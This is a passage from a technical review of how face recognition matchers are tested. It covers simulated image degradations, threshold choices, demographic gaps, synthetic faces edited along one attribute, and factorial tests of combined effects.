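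Grm and colleagues trained one copy of each design, so chance during training may also have influenced these rankings. Pangelinan and colleagues used ten copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. In searches for men who each had one photograph in the database, all ten copies returned the same person when the search photograph was undamaged. When the search photograph was reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, the ten copies returned an average of 3.6 different people. The copies could still have similar overall error rates, but a small difference between two designs on badly degraded images may disappear after retraining.

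### When the threshold adapts to the damage

Grm and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all 6,000 pairs that a network judges correctly. Random guessing gives 50%, and an accuracy of 90% means 600 wrong decisions. Accuracy counts false matches and false non-matches together, so it doesn't show which kind of error the degradation increased.

The team followed the LFW rules and chose a new threshold for each fold. If they chose it using equally degraded pairs from the other folds, as is usual, the threshold adapted to the degradation. As with separate thresholds for each pose, the published curves may therefore understate how much accuracy a system with a fixed threshold would lose.

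### Putting blur and compression on one scale

A finding that blur matters more than compression depends on the strengths chosen for each. Blur is measured in pixels and JPEG quality on an arbitrary scale, so there is no natural way to decide which quality setting corresponds to a blur of σ = 5. The effect of a given σ also depends on the size of the face. A blur of four pixels is twice as large relative to a face with eyes 36 pixels apart as it is to one with eyes 72 pixels apart.

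Kang and colleagues tested 19 networks on 20 kinds of image damage, each at five strengths. The accuracy figures below are averages over all the networks and strengths. On undamaged LFW photographs, the networks' average accuracy was 99.4%.

| Property | Grm and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Factors of 1.5 to 9: large losses | Settings of 0.1 to 0.5, on another scale: 98.7% |
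| Contrast | 79% to 3% of contrast left: small losses | 40% to 5% left: 89.2% |
| JPEG quality | 40 to 1: small losses | 25 to 7: 98.6% |

The two studies rank brightness and contrast in opposite orders. Kang and colleagues' mildest contrast setting removes 60% of the contrast, which is about the largest reduction covered by Grm and colleagues' reassuring statement. Lowering contrast loses detail only through rounding, so 40% contrast leaves about 100 of the 256 brightness levels, while 5% leaves about 14. Clipping destroys more detail, since a brightness factor of 9 turns every pixel value above 28 pure white. The different ranges tested may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also used different networks and Kang and colleagues seem to have degraded both images of each pair.

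The names of the factors can be misleading too. *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (2016), which Grm and colleagues later extended, multiplied every colour value by a constant between 0.2 and 2.0 and called this a change of contrast. Grm and colleagues called the same operation a change of brightness, so a reader comparing results has to compare the formulas.

Averaging can also hide differences between kinds of damage. Kang and colleagues report an average accuracy of only 86.9% for defocus blur, while colour shifts and pixelation were nearly harmless. They group all three as damage from the camera sensor, which they describe as having a negligible effect on most networks.

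One remedy is to weight each strength by how often it occurs in use. If a share wₖ of the images has strength k, and the FNMR is eₖ at that strength and e₀ without damage, the factor adds

Σ wₖ × (eₖ − e₀)

to the overall FNMR. Here is an invented example in which e₀ is 1%:

| Damage | Share of images | FNMR | Added to overall FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 18% | 2% | 0.18 points |
| Strong blur | 2% | 20% | 0.38 points |
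| Moderate compression | 50% | 1.4% | 0.20 points |
| Heavy compression | 20% | 3% | 0.40 points |

Strong blur is by far the most harmful condition for a single image, but compression adds slightly more errors overall (0.60 points, against 0.56 for blur). The calculation requires an estimate of how blurred and compressed the images in use are, and it treats each factor separately, although a photograph can be both blurred and compressed.

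*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) puts contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution on a common scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for the original image. Values for different properties are not necessarily comparable, because the researchers had to decide how much blur and how much darkening counts as the end of the scale.

An automatic image quality score could serve as the common scale if it predicted errors well. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tested four such scores on damaged photographs of objects, using each score to predict whether a network would classify an image correctly. The predictions scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A general-purpose score is therefore a poor measure of how much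 a degradation will harm a network, though face-specific scores may do better.

Researchers can also match the strengths of degradations by their effect on recognition. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) found that the same degradations affected accuracy differently on real and synthetic faces, and adjusted the strengths until the accuracies matched. Pangelinan and colleagues chose a resolution of 18 × 18 pixels because earlier work had found its effect roughly equal to that of a blur with σ = 4. This is reasonable for building comparable test sets, but the team then reports that the type of degradation matters far less than its severity, a result that their choice of strengths made likely.

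### An average over LFW's own photographs

A strength curve shows the average effect of extra damage on the photographs in the benchmark, some of which are already damaged. When one Gaussian blur is applied after another, the squares of their σ values add. A blur with σ = 2 therefore takes a perfectly sharp picture from 0 to 2, but takes a picture that already has σ = 3 only to √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. The same setting would change a set of sharp passport photographs more than a set of blurred ones.

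The effect can also depend on pose. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) varied motion blur in both images of a pair and found that it mattered mainly when the two poses were similar. When the poses were very different, the commercial system was presumably already doing badly, so blur could reduce its accuracy less. An average over both kinds of pair would understate the effect of blur at a passport gate, where both faces are frontal.

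Separate curves for frontal and profile pairs would solve this. Blur still causes the rise in errors along each curve, but the difference between the curves may have a cause other than pose, because the profile photographs may also be darker or show different people.

### Starting from a perfect match

Psychologists measure perception by changing a stimulus in small steps and recording when people stop responding correctly. Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, applied this approach to five face recognition algorithms:

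1. They took 1,000 LFW images and removed the people who caused errors even without any damage.
2. They fixed a threshold for each algorithm.
3. They degraded each remaining image at 200 strengths, spaced more closely near the original.
4. They searched for each degraded image among the originals and plotted the share of correct matches at each strength, which gives an *item-response curve*.

The database contains the undamaged version of each degraded picture, so the two images differ only in the damage. This gives a clean measure of how much damage an algorithm tolerates, but it also makes the task easier than a real search. In a real search, the two photographs already differ in pose, age and lighting, so a little blur may be enough to push the score below the threshold.

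The curves showed differences that LFW scores had not. FaceNet and OpenFace are two public programs based on the same Google design. FaceNet was 99.2% accurate on LFW and OpenFace 92.9%, but FaceNet failed at much milder damage in most of the tests. Richard Webster and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that FaceNet's developers had removed difficult images, such as partly hidden faces, from its training set. But the programs also differed in network architecture and face alignment, so this comparison, like a mixed benchmark, can't isolate the cause. Settling the question would require retraining FaceNet with the difficult images put back.

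Rankings based on these curves call for caution because the algorithms were not set to the same false match rate. Under the published procedure, the preferred threshold is the highest one that causes no errors on undamaged images. Because an image matches itself perfectly, that threshold could be extremely strict, and its strictness could vary between algorithms. OpenBR, an older program with hand-designed features, tolerated damage better than FaceNet and OpenFace in most experiments. However, it was the only one of the five algorithms for which the first step removed anyone, so it was tested on an easier set of people.

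### The same damage in different groups

The same operation can remove more information from one person's image than from another's. In *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2021) degraded one image in each pair of controlled photographs, mostly from MORPH. They tested four networks on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs from each group, at an FMR of 1%. They call their results "verification accuracy", but the values fall as low as 1%, so they must be the share of genuine pairs accepted.

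| Brightness factor | ResNet50, light skin | ResNet50, dark skin | ArcFace, light skin | ArcFace, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 98.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 28.0% | 79.3% | 91.9% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 43.8% | 85.5% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 16.1% | 60.1% |

Clipping probably explains much of this. Multiplying pixel values by 1.5 turns every value above 170 white, so skin with a value of 180 loses all its detail, while skin with a value of 120 becomes 180 and keeps its detail. Majumdar and colleagues only brightened the photographs, and darkening them might well have reversed the result.

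The gap also depends on the strength of the overexposure. For ResNet50, it grows from 0.4 to 51 percentage points, then shrinks to about one because the network has almost stopped working for both groups; guessing at this FMR would accept about 1% of genuine pairs. Testing only at a factor of 2.5 would suggest that overexposure affects both groups equally.

Blur widened the gap in acceptance rates between men and women. Before blurring, the network LightCNN-29 accepted 100% of men's genuine pairs and 99.8% of women's. At σ = 4, it accepted 84.7% and 72.3%. Majumdar and colleagues describe this as an unbiased model becoming biased, but the women's scores may have been closer to the threshold from the start. Suppose genuine scores average 0.70 for men and 0.66 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.08 and a threshold of 0.40. The matcher then rejects almost no genuine pairs. If blur lowers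 every score by the same 0.25, it rejects 27% of men's pairs and 45% of women's.

Comparing the loss in score for each group would distinguish between the two explanations. Majumdar and colleagues made a similar comparison between blurred images and clear versions of the same images. For ResNet50, similarity fell further in some groups than in others, so unequal losses seem to be at least part of the explanation.

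### Recent matchers

Leading networks make so few errors on undamaged LFW pairs that the benchmark hardly distinguishes them. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) calls such saturated sets uninformative and uses other photographs to measure how compression affects four public matchers. In Kang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on undamaged photographs poorly predicted accuracy on damaged ones. TopoFR, a network from 2024, was right for 99.8% of undamaged pairs and ArcFace for 99.5%, but over all the kinds of damage TopoFR averaged 92.5% and ArcFace 95.2%.

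A result for one trained network called "ArcFace" does not necessarily apply to others with that name. The version that Kang and colleagues tested was more robust to salt-and-pepper noise than the other 18 networks. A different version, tested by Majumdar and colleagues, accepted only 72% of men's genuine pairs when the noise affected 3% of pixels, while LightCNN-29 accepted 99.8%.

Recent networks can still fail abruptly. Pangelinan and colleagues tested ten networks trained with AdaFace, a method suited to poor images. For men with one photograph each in the database, all ten networks returned the same name in 99.9% of searches with undamaged photographs, 78% at 18 × 18 pixels, and only 28% at 14 × 14 pixels. Between those last two sizes, the distance between the eyes shrank from about six pixels to five. A test that skipped from the original to 14 × 14 pixels would miss how suddenly performance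 drops, so an analyst should test more levels of degradation wherever a curve turns steep.

### Artificial and real damage

A perturbation test measures the effect of a simulated change to the image, which may look different from real damage. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, whereas Gaussian blur spreads it into a spot that fades toward the edges. Motion blur has a direction, which Gaussian blur lacks. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) points out that uniform blur is a simple way to imitate a lens focused at the wrong distance. When only part of the scene is out of focus, imitating the blur requires knowing the distance to each part of the scene.

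The order of the degradations also matters. *Learning Warped Guidance for Blind Face Restoration* (2018) models a poor photograph by blurring the image, reducing its size, adding noise and compressing it, in that order. Blurring a finished photograph also smooths away the noise and compression marks already in it, so the result can be blurred but unnaturally clean.

Black patches and clipping also differ from the real conditions they imitate. Sunglasses have frames, reflections and sometimes partly visible eyes, and a network may have seen thousands of them in training but few black rectangles. In real overexposure, too much light reaches the sensor before the camera adjusts tones and saves the file. Multiplying the saved pixel values brightens the image after those adjustments.

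Direct comparisons of artificial and real blur or overexposure in face recognition are hard to find, but *Masked Face Recognition* (Damer, Boutros and colleagues, 2021) compares artificial and real face masks. For the study, 48 people filmed themselves with webcams on three days, with and without their own masks. The team also drew masks on the unmasked pictures, using the method from NIST's mask tests. In the table, the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where FNMR and FMR are equal.

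| Masked picture against an unmasked one | ArcFace, real masks | ArcFace, drawn masks | Commercial matcher, real masks | Commercial matcher, drawn masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| FNMR at an FMR of 0.1% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Damer and colleagues conclude that drawn masks harm recognition less than real ones. *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (2021) likewise reports higher quality scores for pictures with drawn masks. But for ArcFace, drawn masks do more harm at an FMR of 0.1%, which is closer to how a secure system would run. The lighting also differed, since half of the pictures with real masks but none of those with drawn masks were taken with the room lights on. NIST's error rates for drawn masks may therefore be too low for real masks, but these results can't reliably correct them.

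An analyst can check whether artificial blur acts like real defocus by photographing a few dozen people twice in quick succession, once in focus and once with the lens deliberately out of focus. The analyst then blurs the sharp pictures by computer until they match the out-of-focus ones on a measure of sharpness, and compares both blurred versions with the same reference photographs. If the artificial blur lowers the genuine scores by about as much as the real blur, the strength curve is a reasonable guide to the effect of defocus with that camera.

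## Generating synthetic faces that differ in one attribute

A filter can blur a photograph, but it can't turn the head, add twenty years or lengthen the hair, because the new picture has to show things that the old one doesn't contain. Researchers can photograph people again with their heads turned or their hair grown out, but they can't photograph the same person with a different ancestry or natural skin tone. An image generator can produce both a face and a version of it with either of those attributes changed.

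The goal is still a pair of images that differ in one property. Unlike a blur filter, which changes each pixel by an exact formula, a generator fills in details that are likely given its training photographs. The analyst therefore has to check that nothing else changed and that the new picture still shows the same person.

### Directions in a generator's internal space

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) turns a list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, into a picture of a face. Developers train it against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from photographs. The latent vector often has 512 numbers, and similar vectors give similar faces.

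Many attributes vary mainly along one direction in the space of these vectors. To find the direction for hair length, an analyst generates several thousand random faces, asks people to rate the hair, and fits a linear regression that predicts the rating from the latent vector z. The regression coefficients form a vector n. Adding a multiple of n gives a similar face with longer hair:

z′ = z + t × n.

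The directions for different attributes overlap. Long hair is more common among women in the training photographs, so moving towards longer hair tends to make a face more feminine. *Orthogonalization* corrects for this by adjusting the hair direction so that moving along it leaves the femininity score unchanged. Suppose z has only two numbers, the direction for hair length is (1, 0), and the direction for femininity is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to z raises the hair score by 1 and the femininity score by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) also raises the hair score by 1, but changes the femininity score by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

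With an overlap of 0.6, the corrected step is 25% longer than the uncorrected one. With an overlap of 0.9, it would be 2.3 times as long as the uncorrected one and could produce faces unlike any in the training photographs.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many steps, usually guided by a text description. They can also edit an existing picture. A 3D face model has separate settings for face shape, skin texture, pose and lighting. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) used a 3D model and a GAN to make faces for an experiment on how similar faces look to people. The 3D model gave precise control of pose and lighting, while the GAN produced more natural-looking faces but gave no explicit control of pose or background.

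### Matched series for testing gender classifiers

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a GAN to test software that classifies faces as male or female, in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. This task is not identity matching, but the method later served as a basis for tests of matchers:

1. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid online workers to rate each one for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, make-up, smiling, hair length and how fake it looked.
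2. They used the ratings to find a direction for each attribute and orthogonalized the directions.
3. They moved a random latent vector to a neutral point for gender, hair length and skin colour.
4. From there they moved both ways along the directions for gender and skin colour, but only towards shorter hair, so the neutral length served as the longer option. This gave eight related faces, one for each combination of male or female, short or longer hair, and light or dark skin.
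5. They made 1,000 such sets, which they call *transects*, and had workers rate all 8,000 faces.
6. They removed faces that looked fake or were hard to classify, and then children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

Five workers rated each attribute of each face, and the study collected all 520,000 ratings in about ten hours. The analysis treated these ratings as the correct answers, so if the team had meant to generate a woman but the workers saw a man, the correct answer for that face was "man".

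The ratings also helped Balakrishnan and colleagues adjust for unintended changes, such as the beard that often appeared when they lengthened a man's hair. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted each classifier's errors from all the rated attributes, so the coefficient for hair length estimated its effect with facial hair held constant. Such a regression has to leave out mediators, which would absorb part of the effect, and it can't adjust for unrated attributes. The team noticed too late that turning dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which a classifier might use as a clue.

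On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all mattered. But on the ordinary photographs in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains portraits of politicians from Scandinavian and African parliaments, both classifiers the team had trained did worst on dark-skinned women, as three commercial systems had done in 2017.

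Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hair. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, so a classifier that tends to mistake short-haired women for men will make most of those mistakes on dark-skinned women. Someone relying on the portraits would add dark-skinned women to the training set, while someone relying on the generated faces would add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

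This is good evidence that hair length confounded the comparison on the portraits, but it doesn't rule out skin colour as a cause of errors in practice. Cameras can expose dark skin badly, and moving a latent vector towards darker skin may not reproduce that. The generator was also trained on a collection in which Caucasian faces were over-represented, so its dark-skinned faces may be less varied than real ones.

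### Human judgement in place of a true identity

Testing a matcher requires knowing whether two images show the same person, but generated faces don't belong to real people. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) relied on human observers to judge whether two generated images showed the same person.

They began with 100 generated faces, chosen from 1,000 for realism and variety. From each they made six versions, a man and a woman in each of three groups (White, Black and East Asian), and treated the resulting 600 faces as 600 people. They then changed one attribute of each person at a time:

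- Pose: the head turned by 15 or 30 degrees to either side.
- Lighting: a strong light from above, below, the left or the right.
- Age: two steps younger and two steps older.
- Expression: two steps towards a frown and two towards a smile.

Each of the 600 people has one original image and 16 altered ones, which makes 10,200 images in total. The team compared each original with images of the same person (12,000 intended genuine pairs) and of three other people of the same sex and group (36,000 intended impostor pairs). But the altered images give only 9,600 genuine pairs, so the other 2,400 seem to compare an original with itself. A matcher always accepts such pairs, which would make the FNMR too low in every group.

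Nine people judged each of the 48,000 pairs on a five-point scale from "likely same" (0) to "likely different" (1). These judgments and the ratings of single images came to 555,000 annotations. For each pair, the team dropped the two lowest and two highest scores and averaged the other five. Pairs with an average of 0.3 or less counted as genuine. For example, if the scores for a pair are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the middle five average 0.25 and the pair counts as genuine. If two of the people who chose 0.25 had chosen 0.5 instead, the average would be 0.35 and the pair would count as an impostor pair.

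After removing unrealistic faces, the team tested three public neural networks. They present the effects as graphs, without numerical estimates:

| Attribute changed | Effect on similarity and errors | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Larger; similarity fell as the head turned | One network did much worse on Black women |
| Expression | Larger | All three did best on White men |
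| Lighting | Smaller | Mostly small, but one network did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Age | Smaller | All three did worst on Black men |

The ranking of the attributes depends on how strongly each one is varied, as it does for blur and compression. Turning the head by 60 degrees or using a dimmer light could change the ranking. The differences between groups are based on 100 generated people per group and about 1,500 impostor pairs per attribute in each group, so the smallest nonzero FMR the test can measure is about 0.07%.

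Using human judgement also changes what counts as an error. Two real photographs of one man are a genuine pair even if nobody would recognize him in both, but in this test a pair becomes an impostor pair if the alteration makes most people see two different men. The hardest genuine pairs are therefore relabelled, and the test counts a false match when a matcher accepts one of them. This measures agreement with people, which is a poor standard for software that recognizes faces better than most people do.

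People tend to be better at recognizing faces from their own demographic group. Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world, but they found no statistical difference in the identity ratings between groups. Annotators may also have judged identity by hair, which is almost identical in images made from the same starting face. When the team removed the hair, the trends were similar.

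### Checking that only one attribute changed

Generators learn which attributes occur together in their training photographs and often change them together, a problem called *entanglement*. *Enjoy Your Editing* (2021) found that earlier methods added glasses when they aged a face. Labeling faces with software can make this worse. Liang and colleagues used a classifier to label the sex and race of 100,000 generated faces before finding the directions. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided classifier labels because any bias in the classifier would carry over to the generated faces.

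Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) measured how common unintended changes are in *CounterFace*, a test set whose final version appeared in June 2026. They generated images of people with a diffusion model, then used either a diffusion method or a GAN to add or remove one of 20 attributes, such as sunglasses, beards and long hair. They did this for eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity, which gave 144,000 candidate pairs. Software then checked candidates for visible artefacts, for the intended change, and for changes in the other attributes. For each combination of attribute and group, it stopped when it had accepted enough pairs or run out of candidates. Of the 26,733 pairs that passed the first two checks, only 11,821 had no unintended change in another attribute on the list.

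When the team kept the pairs with unintended changes, the FNMR rose for all six matchers in most combinations of attribute and group. The increase was small for hairstyles and hair colours but large for facial hair and for attributes that cover the face. Without this check, the test would have overstated how much beards and sunglasses raise the FNMR. However, the rejected pairs may also contain stronger versions of the intended change, which could explain some of the increase.

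Identity is harder to check. According to *Self-Conditioned Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022), larger steps are more likely to change the intended attribute but also more likely to lose the person's identity. Researchers commonly use a matcher to measure how well an edit preserves identity. *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs* (2023), for instance, used the average ArcFace similarity between the original and edited images. This is circular if the images are then used to test matchers, because keeping only the pairs that ArcFace accepts would guarantee ArcFace a good result.

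Ramesh and colleagues asked people instead. In a survey of 1,583 pairs, a majority saw the same person in 95% of them. The remaining 5% is more than the FNMR of the best matchers for many attributes. Each combination has at most 75 pairs, so an FNMR of 2.7% means two failures, and both could come from edits that changed the person. (The survey included pairs that the software had rejected, so the true share among the kept pairs may be below 5%.)

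Artefacts are a third possible cause of errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that people rated as fake, as did Liang and colleagues. Ramesh and colleagues found visible distortions that their software had missed in 27 of the 1,583 surveyed pairs (1.7%). But a matcher may react to patterns that people don't notice. A useful control is to pass an image through the generator without changing any attribute and measure how far its similarity to the original falls. Ramesh and colleagues reduced this problem for their GAN edits by comparing each edited face with the GAN's reconstruction of the original, so that both images contained reconstruction artefacts.

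### When the editor may be at fault

Ramesh and colleagues set each matcher's threshold to give an FMR of 0.1% on generated faces. The table shows the FNMRs for the public network AdaFace and Amazon's commercial service Rekognition.

| Attribute changed | AdaFace, White men | AdaFace, East Asian men | Amazon, White men | Amazon, East Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
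| Sunglasses | 9.3% | 39.2% | 2.7% | 24.0% |
| Face mask | 10.7% | 32.9% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Thick beard | 2.7% | 32.4% | 2.7% | 24.0% |
| Shoulder-length hair | 0% | 28.0% | 0% | 28.0% |

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that matchers perform poorly on East Asian men with beards because the training photographs include few such faces. That is plausible, but the editing software was also trained on photographs, so it may distort these faces more than others.

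The results for long hair make this alternative hard to dismiss. Hair at the edge of the face had no effect on either matcher for White men. For East Asian men, the four matchers in the main results all had FNMRs between 28% and 37%. The rates would probably be this similar if lengthening the hair had also altered the face. The survey can't show whether it did, because it covered only about ten pairs per combination, half of which the software had rejected. The team could ask people to judge whether each of the 75 pairs shows the same person. Photographing a few dozen East Asian men with and without a long wig would test this more directly, by showing whether the same matchers reject them.

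### The same design for detecting generated faces

In *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) used matched groups to study software that detects generated faces. They listed 25 attributes and generated four images of each of the 46,656 possible combinations with a GAN, and four more with a diffusion model. To measure the effect of heavy make-up, for example, they compared detection rates between sets of images that differed only in that label, and averaged the differences.

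This comparison can find effects that overall averages miss. For one detector, the averages for faces with and without heavy make-up did not differ significantly (p = 0.72) because variation in the other attributes hid the effect, but the matched comparison showed a clear difference (p below 0.001).

The matched images share a list of labels but don't show the same face, and the generators could not have followed every list. Some lists combine baldness with blond hair. The only options for facial hair are a moustache, a beard or both, so a generator that followed the labels literally would give everyone facial hair, including children. If a generator ignores a label, the study compares groups that don't differ as intended.

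### Agreement with real photographs

Results from generated faces can be unreliable even when they look exact. In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) combined a GAN with diffusion edits and attributed 42% of the remaining differences between demographic groups to lighting. But they report a maximum gap between groups of 6.3 percentage points in ArcFace's verification rate, while the rates in their table differ by at most 4.4 points. For AdaFace, they report 2.5 points, while the table gives 1.3. The 42% figure is not usable until someone explains these discrepancies.

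One way to check a generated test set is to compare its ranking of matchers with the ranking from real photographs. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used 24 networks to compare 12 generated sets with seven real benchmarks. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

| Generated set | Made for | Average rank correlation with real benchmarks |
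|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | Training | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | Training | 0.87 |
| SynMulti-PIE | Testing | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | Testing | −0.52 |

The sets made for testing did worst. ControlFace10k, described in *SIG* (2024), contains 3,336 generated people, each seen from the front, left and right in ideal light and focus. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that its different people look too much alike, so its impostor pairs get unnaturally high scores, and the set is not a useful test despite its precise control of pose. MorphFace and Vec2Face agree with mixed benchmarks, but that doesn't make them suitable for finding the causes of errors, which would require pairs that differ in only one attribute.

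Geradts checked differences between groups in a similar way. For a commercial matcher, the groups' ranking by false match rate on generated faces correlated at 0.75 with their ranking on real photographs, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 0.93. Geradts concluded that generated faces show the direction of group differences but not their size.

Even the direction of an effect may depend on the generator. Geradts ranked the groups by the matchers' similarity scores between their members. The ranking from the main generator's faces correlated with the ranking from real faces at 0.75 to 0.82, but the ranking from a second generator's faces correlated at only 0.36 to 0.46. Geradts recommends always using a second generator and at least one set of real photographs. For a single attribute such as hair length, that would involve repeating the edit with another generator and photographing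 some real people with their hair up and down.

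## Combined effects and the cause of a single error

A test that changes one property of a good photograph shows what that property does to good photographs. Many real failures combine several problems, whose joint effect can be much larger than one-factor tests suggest. Measuring it takes a *factorial* test, which covers combinations of conditions as well as each condition alone. Suppose a matcher has these FNMRs at one fixed threshold:

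| | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 2% | 5% |
| Profile | 8% | 30% |

One-factor tests would cover every cell except the 30% for blurred profile pairs. Blur alone adds 3 percentage points to the 2% baseline and pose alone adds 6, so an analyst who added these effects would expect an error rate of 11% for those pairs. The actual rise is 28 points, of which the separate effects account for 9 and their interaction for 19.

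Such a jump can arise before the matcher compares any faces. A landmark program may work on a blurred frontal face and on a sharp profile, but fail when a face is both blurred and turned. Many one-factor tests exclude this failure by design. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* produces each aligned face in five sizes, from 64 to 224 pixels, with identical framing, so that only resolution changes. In *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality*, a commercial program failed to find the eyes in most of the surveillance-view, blurred, noisy or low-resolution pictures. The study therefore used eye positions marked by hand, which removed that part of the joint effect from its results.

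### When a second problem adds less

Interactions can also make a joint effect smaller. In the same study, lower resolution and noise, like motion blur, reduced accuracy more when the two poses were similar. The researchers compared surveillance-view pictures with references that were either frontal or from a nearby camera angle. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. It reached about 95% with the nearby angle and about 75% with a frontal reference, so the frontal comparisons had less accuracy to lose.

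Another experiment in that work shows how a one-factor test can suggest the wrong cause, in this case an inaccurate eye detector. It used frontal pictures and five older algorithms, whose training and reference images had hand-marked eyes. Accuracy dropped sharply for most of the algorithms when a commercial detector located the eyes in only the new pictures, but was comparable to that with hand-marked eyes, or slightly lower, when the detector processed all the images. The detector placed the eyes about three pixels higher or lower than people did, so the drop came from mixing two definitions of the eye's centre.

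### Sharing out the 28 points

People often want to know how much of a joint effect belongs to each factor. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Added by blur | Added by pose |
|---|---|---|
| Blur first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Pose first | 30 − 8 = 22 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
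| Average | 12.5 | 15.5 |

The averages add up to 28. With two factors, each average is the factor's separate effect plus half of the interaction: 3 + 9.5 for blur and 6 + 9.5 for pose. The equal split is a convention that comes from weighting both orders equally. The result also depends on starting from a sharp frontal pair and on measuring in percentage points.

These averages are a poor guide to how much a repair will help. Removing blur lowers the error rate by 3 points at a gate where everyone faces the camera, but by 22 points where the camera captures everyone in profile. The average of 12.5 points applies only when half the pairs are frontal and half are profile, with blur equally common in both.

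The division also does not identify a mechanism. The same four error rates could come from a landmark program that fails on blurred profiles, or from a network that loses too much detail. Rerunning the blurred profile pairs with hand-marked landmarks would help distinguish the two. If the FNMR fell from 30% to about 11%, alignment would explain most of the interaction.

### How large the interaction is depends on the scale

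The 19 points are what remains after adding the effects in percentage points, but effects may combine in other ways. A GLMM, for example, adds them in log-odds. The log-odds of rejection are −3.89 at 2%, −2.94 at 5% and −2.44 at 8%, so blur adds 0.95 and pose adds 1.45. Together they give −3.89 + 0.95 + 1.45 = −1.49, which is a rejection rate of about 18%.

| How the effects combine | Predicted FNMR with both | Left unexplained |
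|---|---|---|
| Percentage points add | 11% | 19 points |
| Normally distributed scores fall by fixed amounts | 16% | 14 points |
| Log-odds add | 18% | 12 points |
| Error rates multiply (2% × 2.5 × 4) | 20% | 10 points |

The second row shows that a threshold alone can produce an interaction in percentage points. If blur lowers every genuine score by 0.41 standard deviations and pose lowers it by 0.65, neither effect on the score depends on the other. But blur moves many pairs close to the threshold, and pose then pushes them below it.

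In this example, the separate effects of blur and profile pose don't add up to their joint effect on any scale. If the FNMR for blurred profile pairs had been 15%, the joint effect would have been larger than expected in percentage points and smaller than expected in log-odds. Percentage points are the natural scale for counting how many people a gate turns away. The choice of scale also changes the Shapley shares, though only slightly here. Blur gets 45% of the rise in percentage points and 42% in log-odds.

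### Pose in clean and in difficult photographs

Lu and colleagues report a hint of such an interaction in real photographs. On the Celebrities in Frontal-Profile dataset, their best network judged 99.7% of frontal pairs correctly and 98.1% of pairs that combined a frontal with a profile face. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, although errors rose about sixfold, from 0.3% to 1.9%. Large yaw differences reduced performance far more on IJB-B and IJB-C. The team attributes this to other difficulties in those benchmarks, which do more harm when combined with pose.

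That is plausible, but the difference has several other possible explanations, including how accuracy was measured. For the celebrity pairs, the team reports accuracy at a threshold chosen for each test, at which false matches and false non-matches are about equally common, roughly 2% each in the profile test. The IJB curves extend to much stricter thresholds. On IJB-B as a whole, the team's combined networks rejected 8% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1% and 29% at an FMR of 0.01%. A stricter threshold alone can therefore increase false non-matches almost fourfold. The choice of measure also mattered in the eye-position experiments in *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality*. When the researchers shifted the eye positions, the area under the ROC curve often stayed stable while errors at a fixed threshold rose sharply.

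Confounding could also produce the gap, for instance if the turned faces in IJB are blurred more often than the frontal ones. The datasets also show different people. Lu and colleagues' explanation also fits poorly with their own conclusion that yaw and an outdoor setting act independently, though setting is only one of the difficulties in IJB.

A factorial test could settle part of this question. An analyst could blur one image in every celebrity pair, both frontal and profile, and apply the same threshold throughout. If blur raised the FNMR much more for the profile pairs than for the frontal pairs, the result would support the team's explanation.

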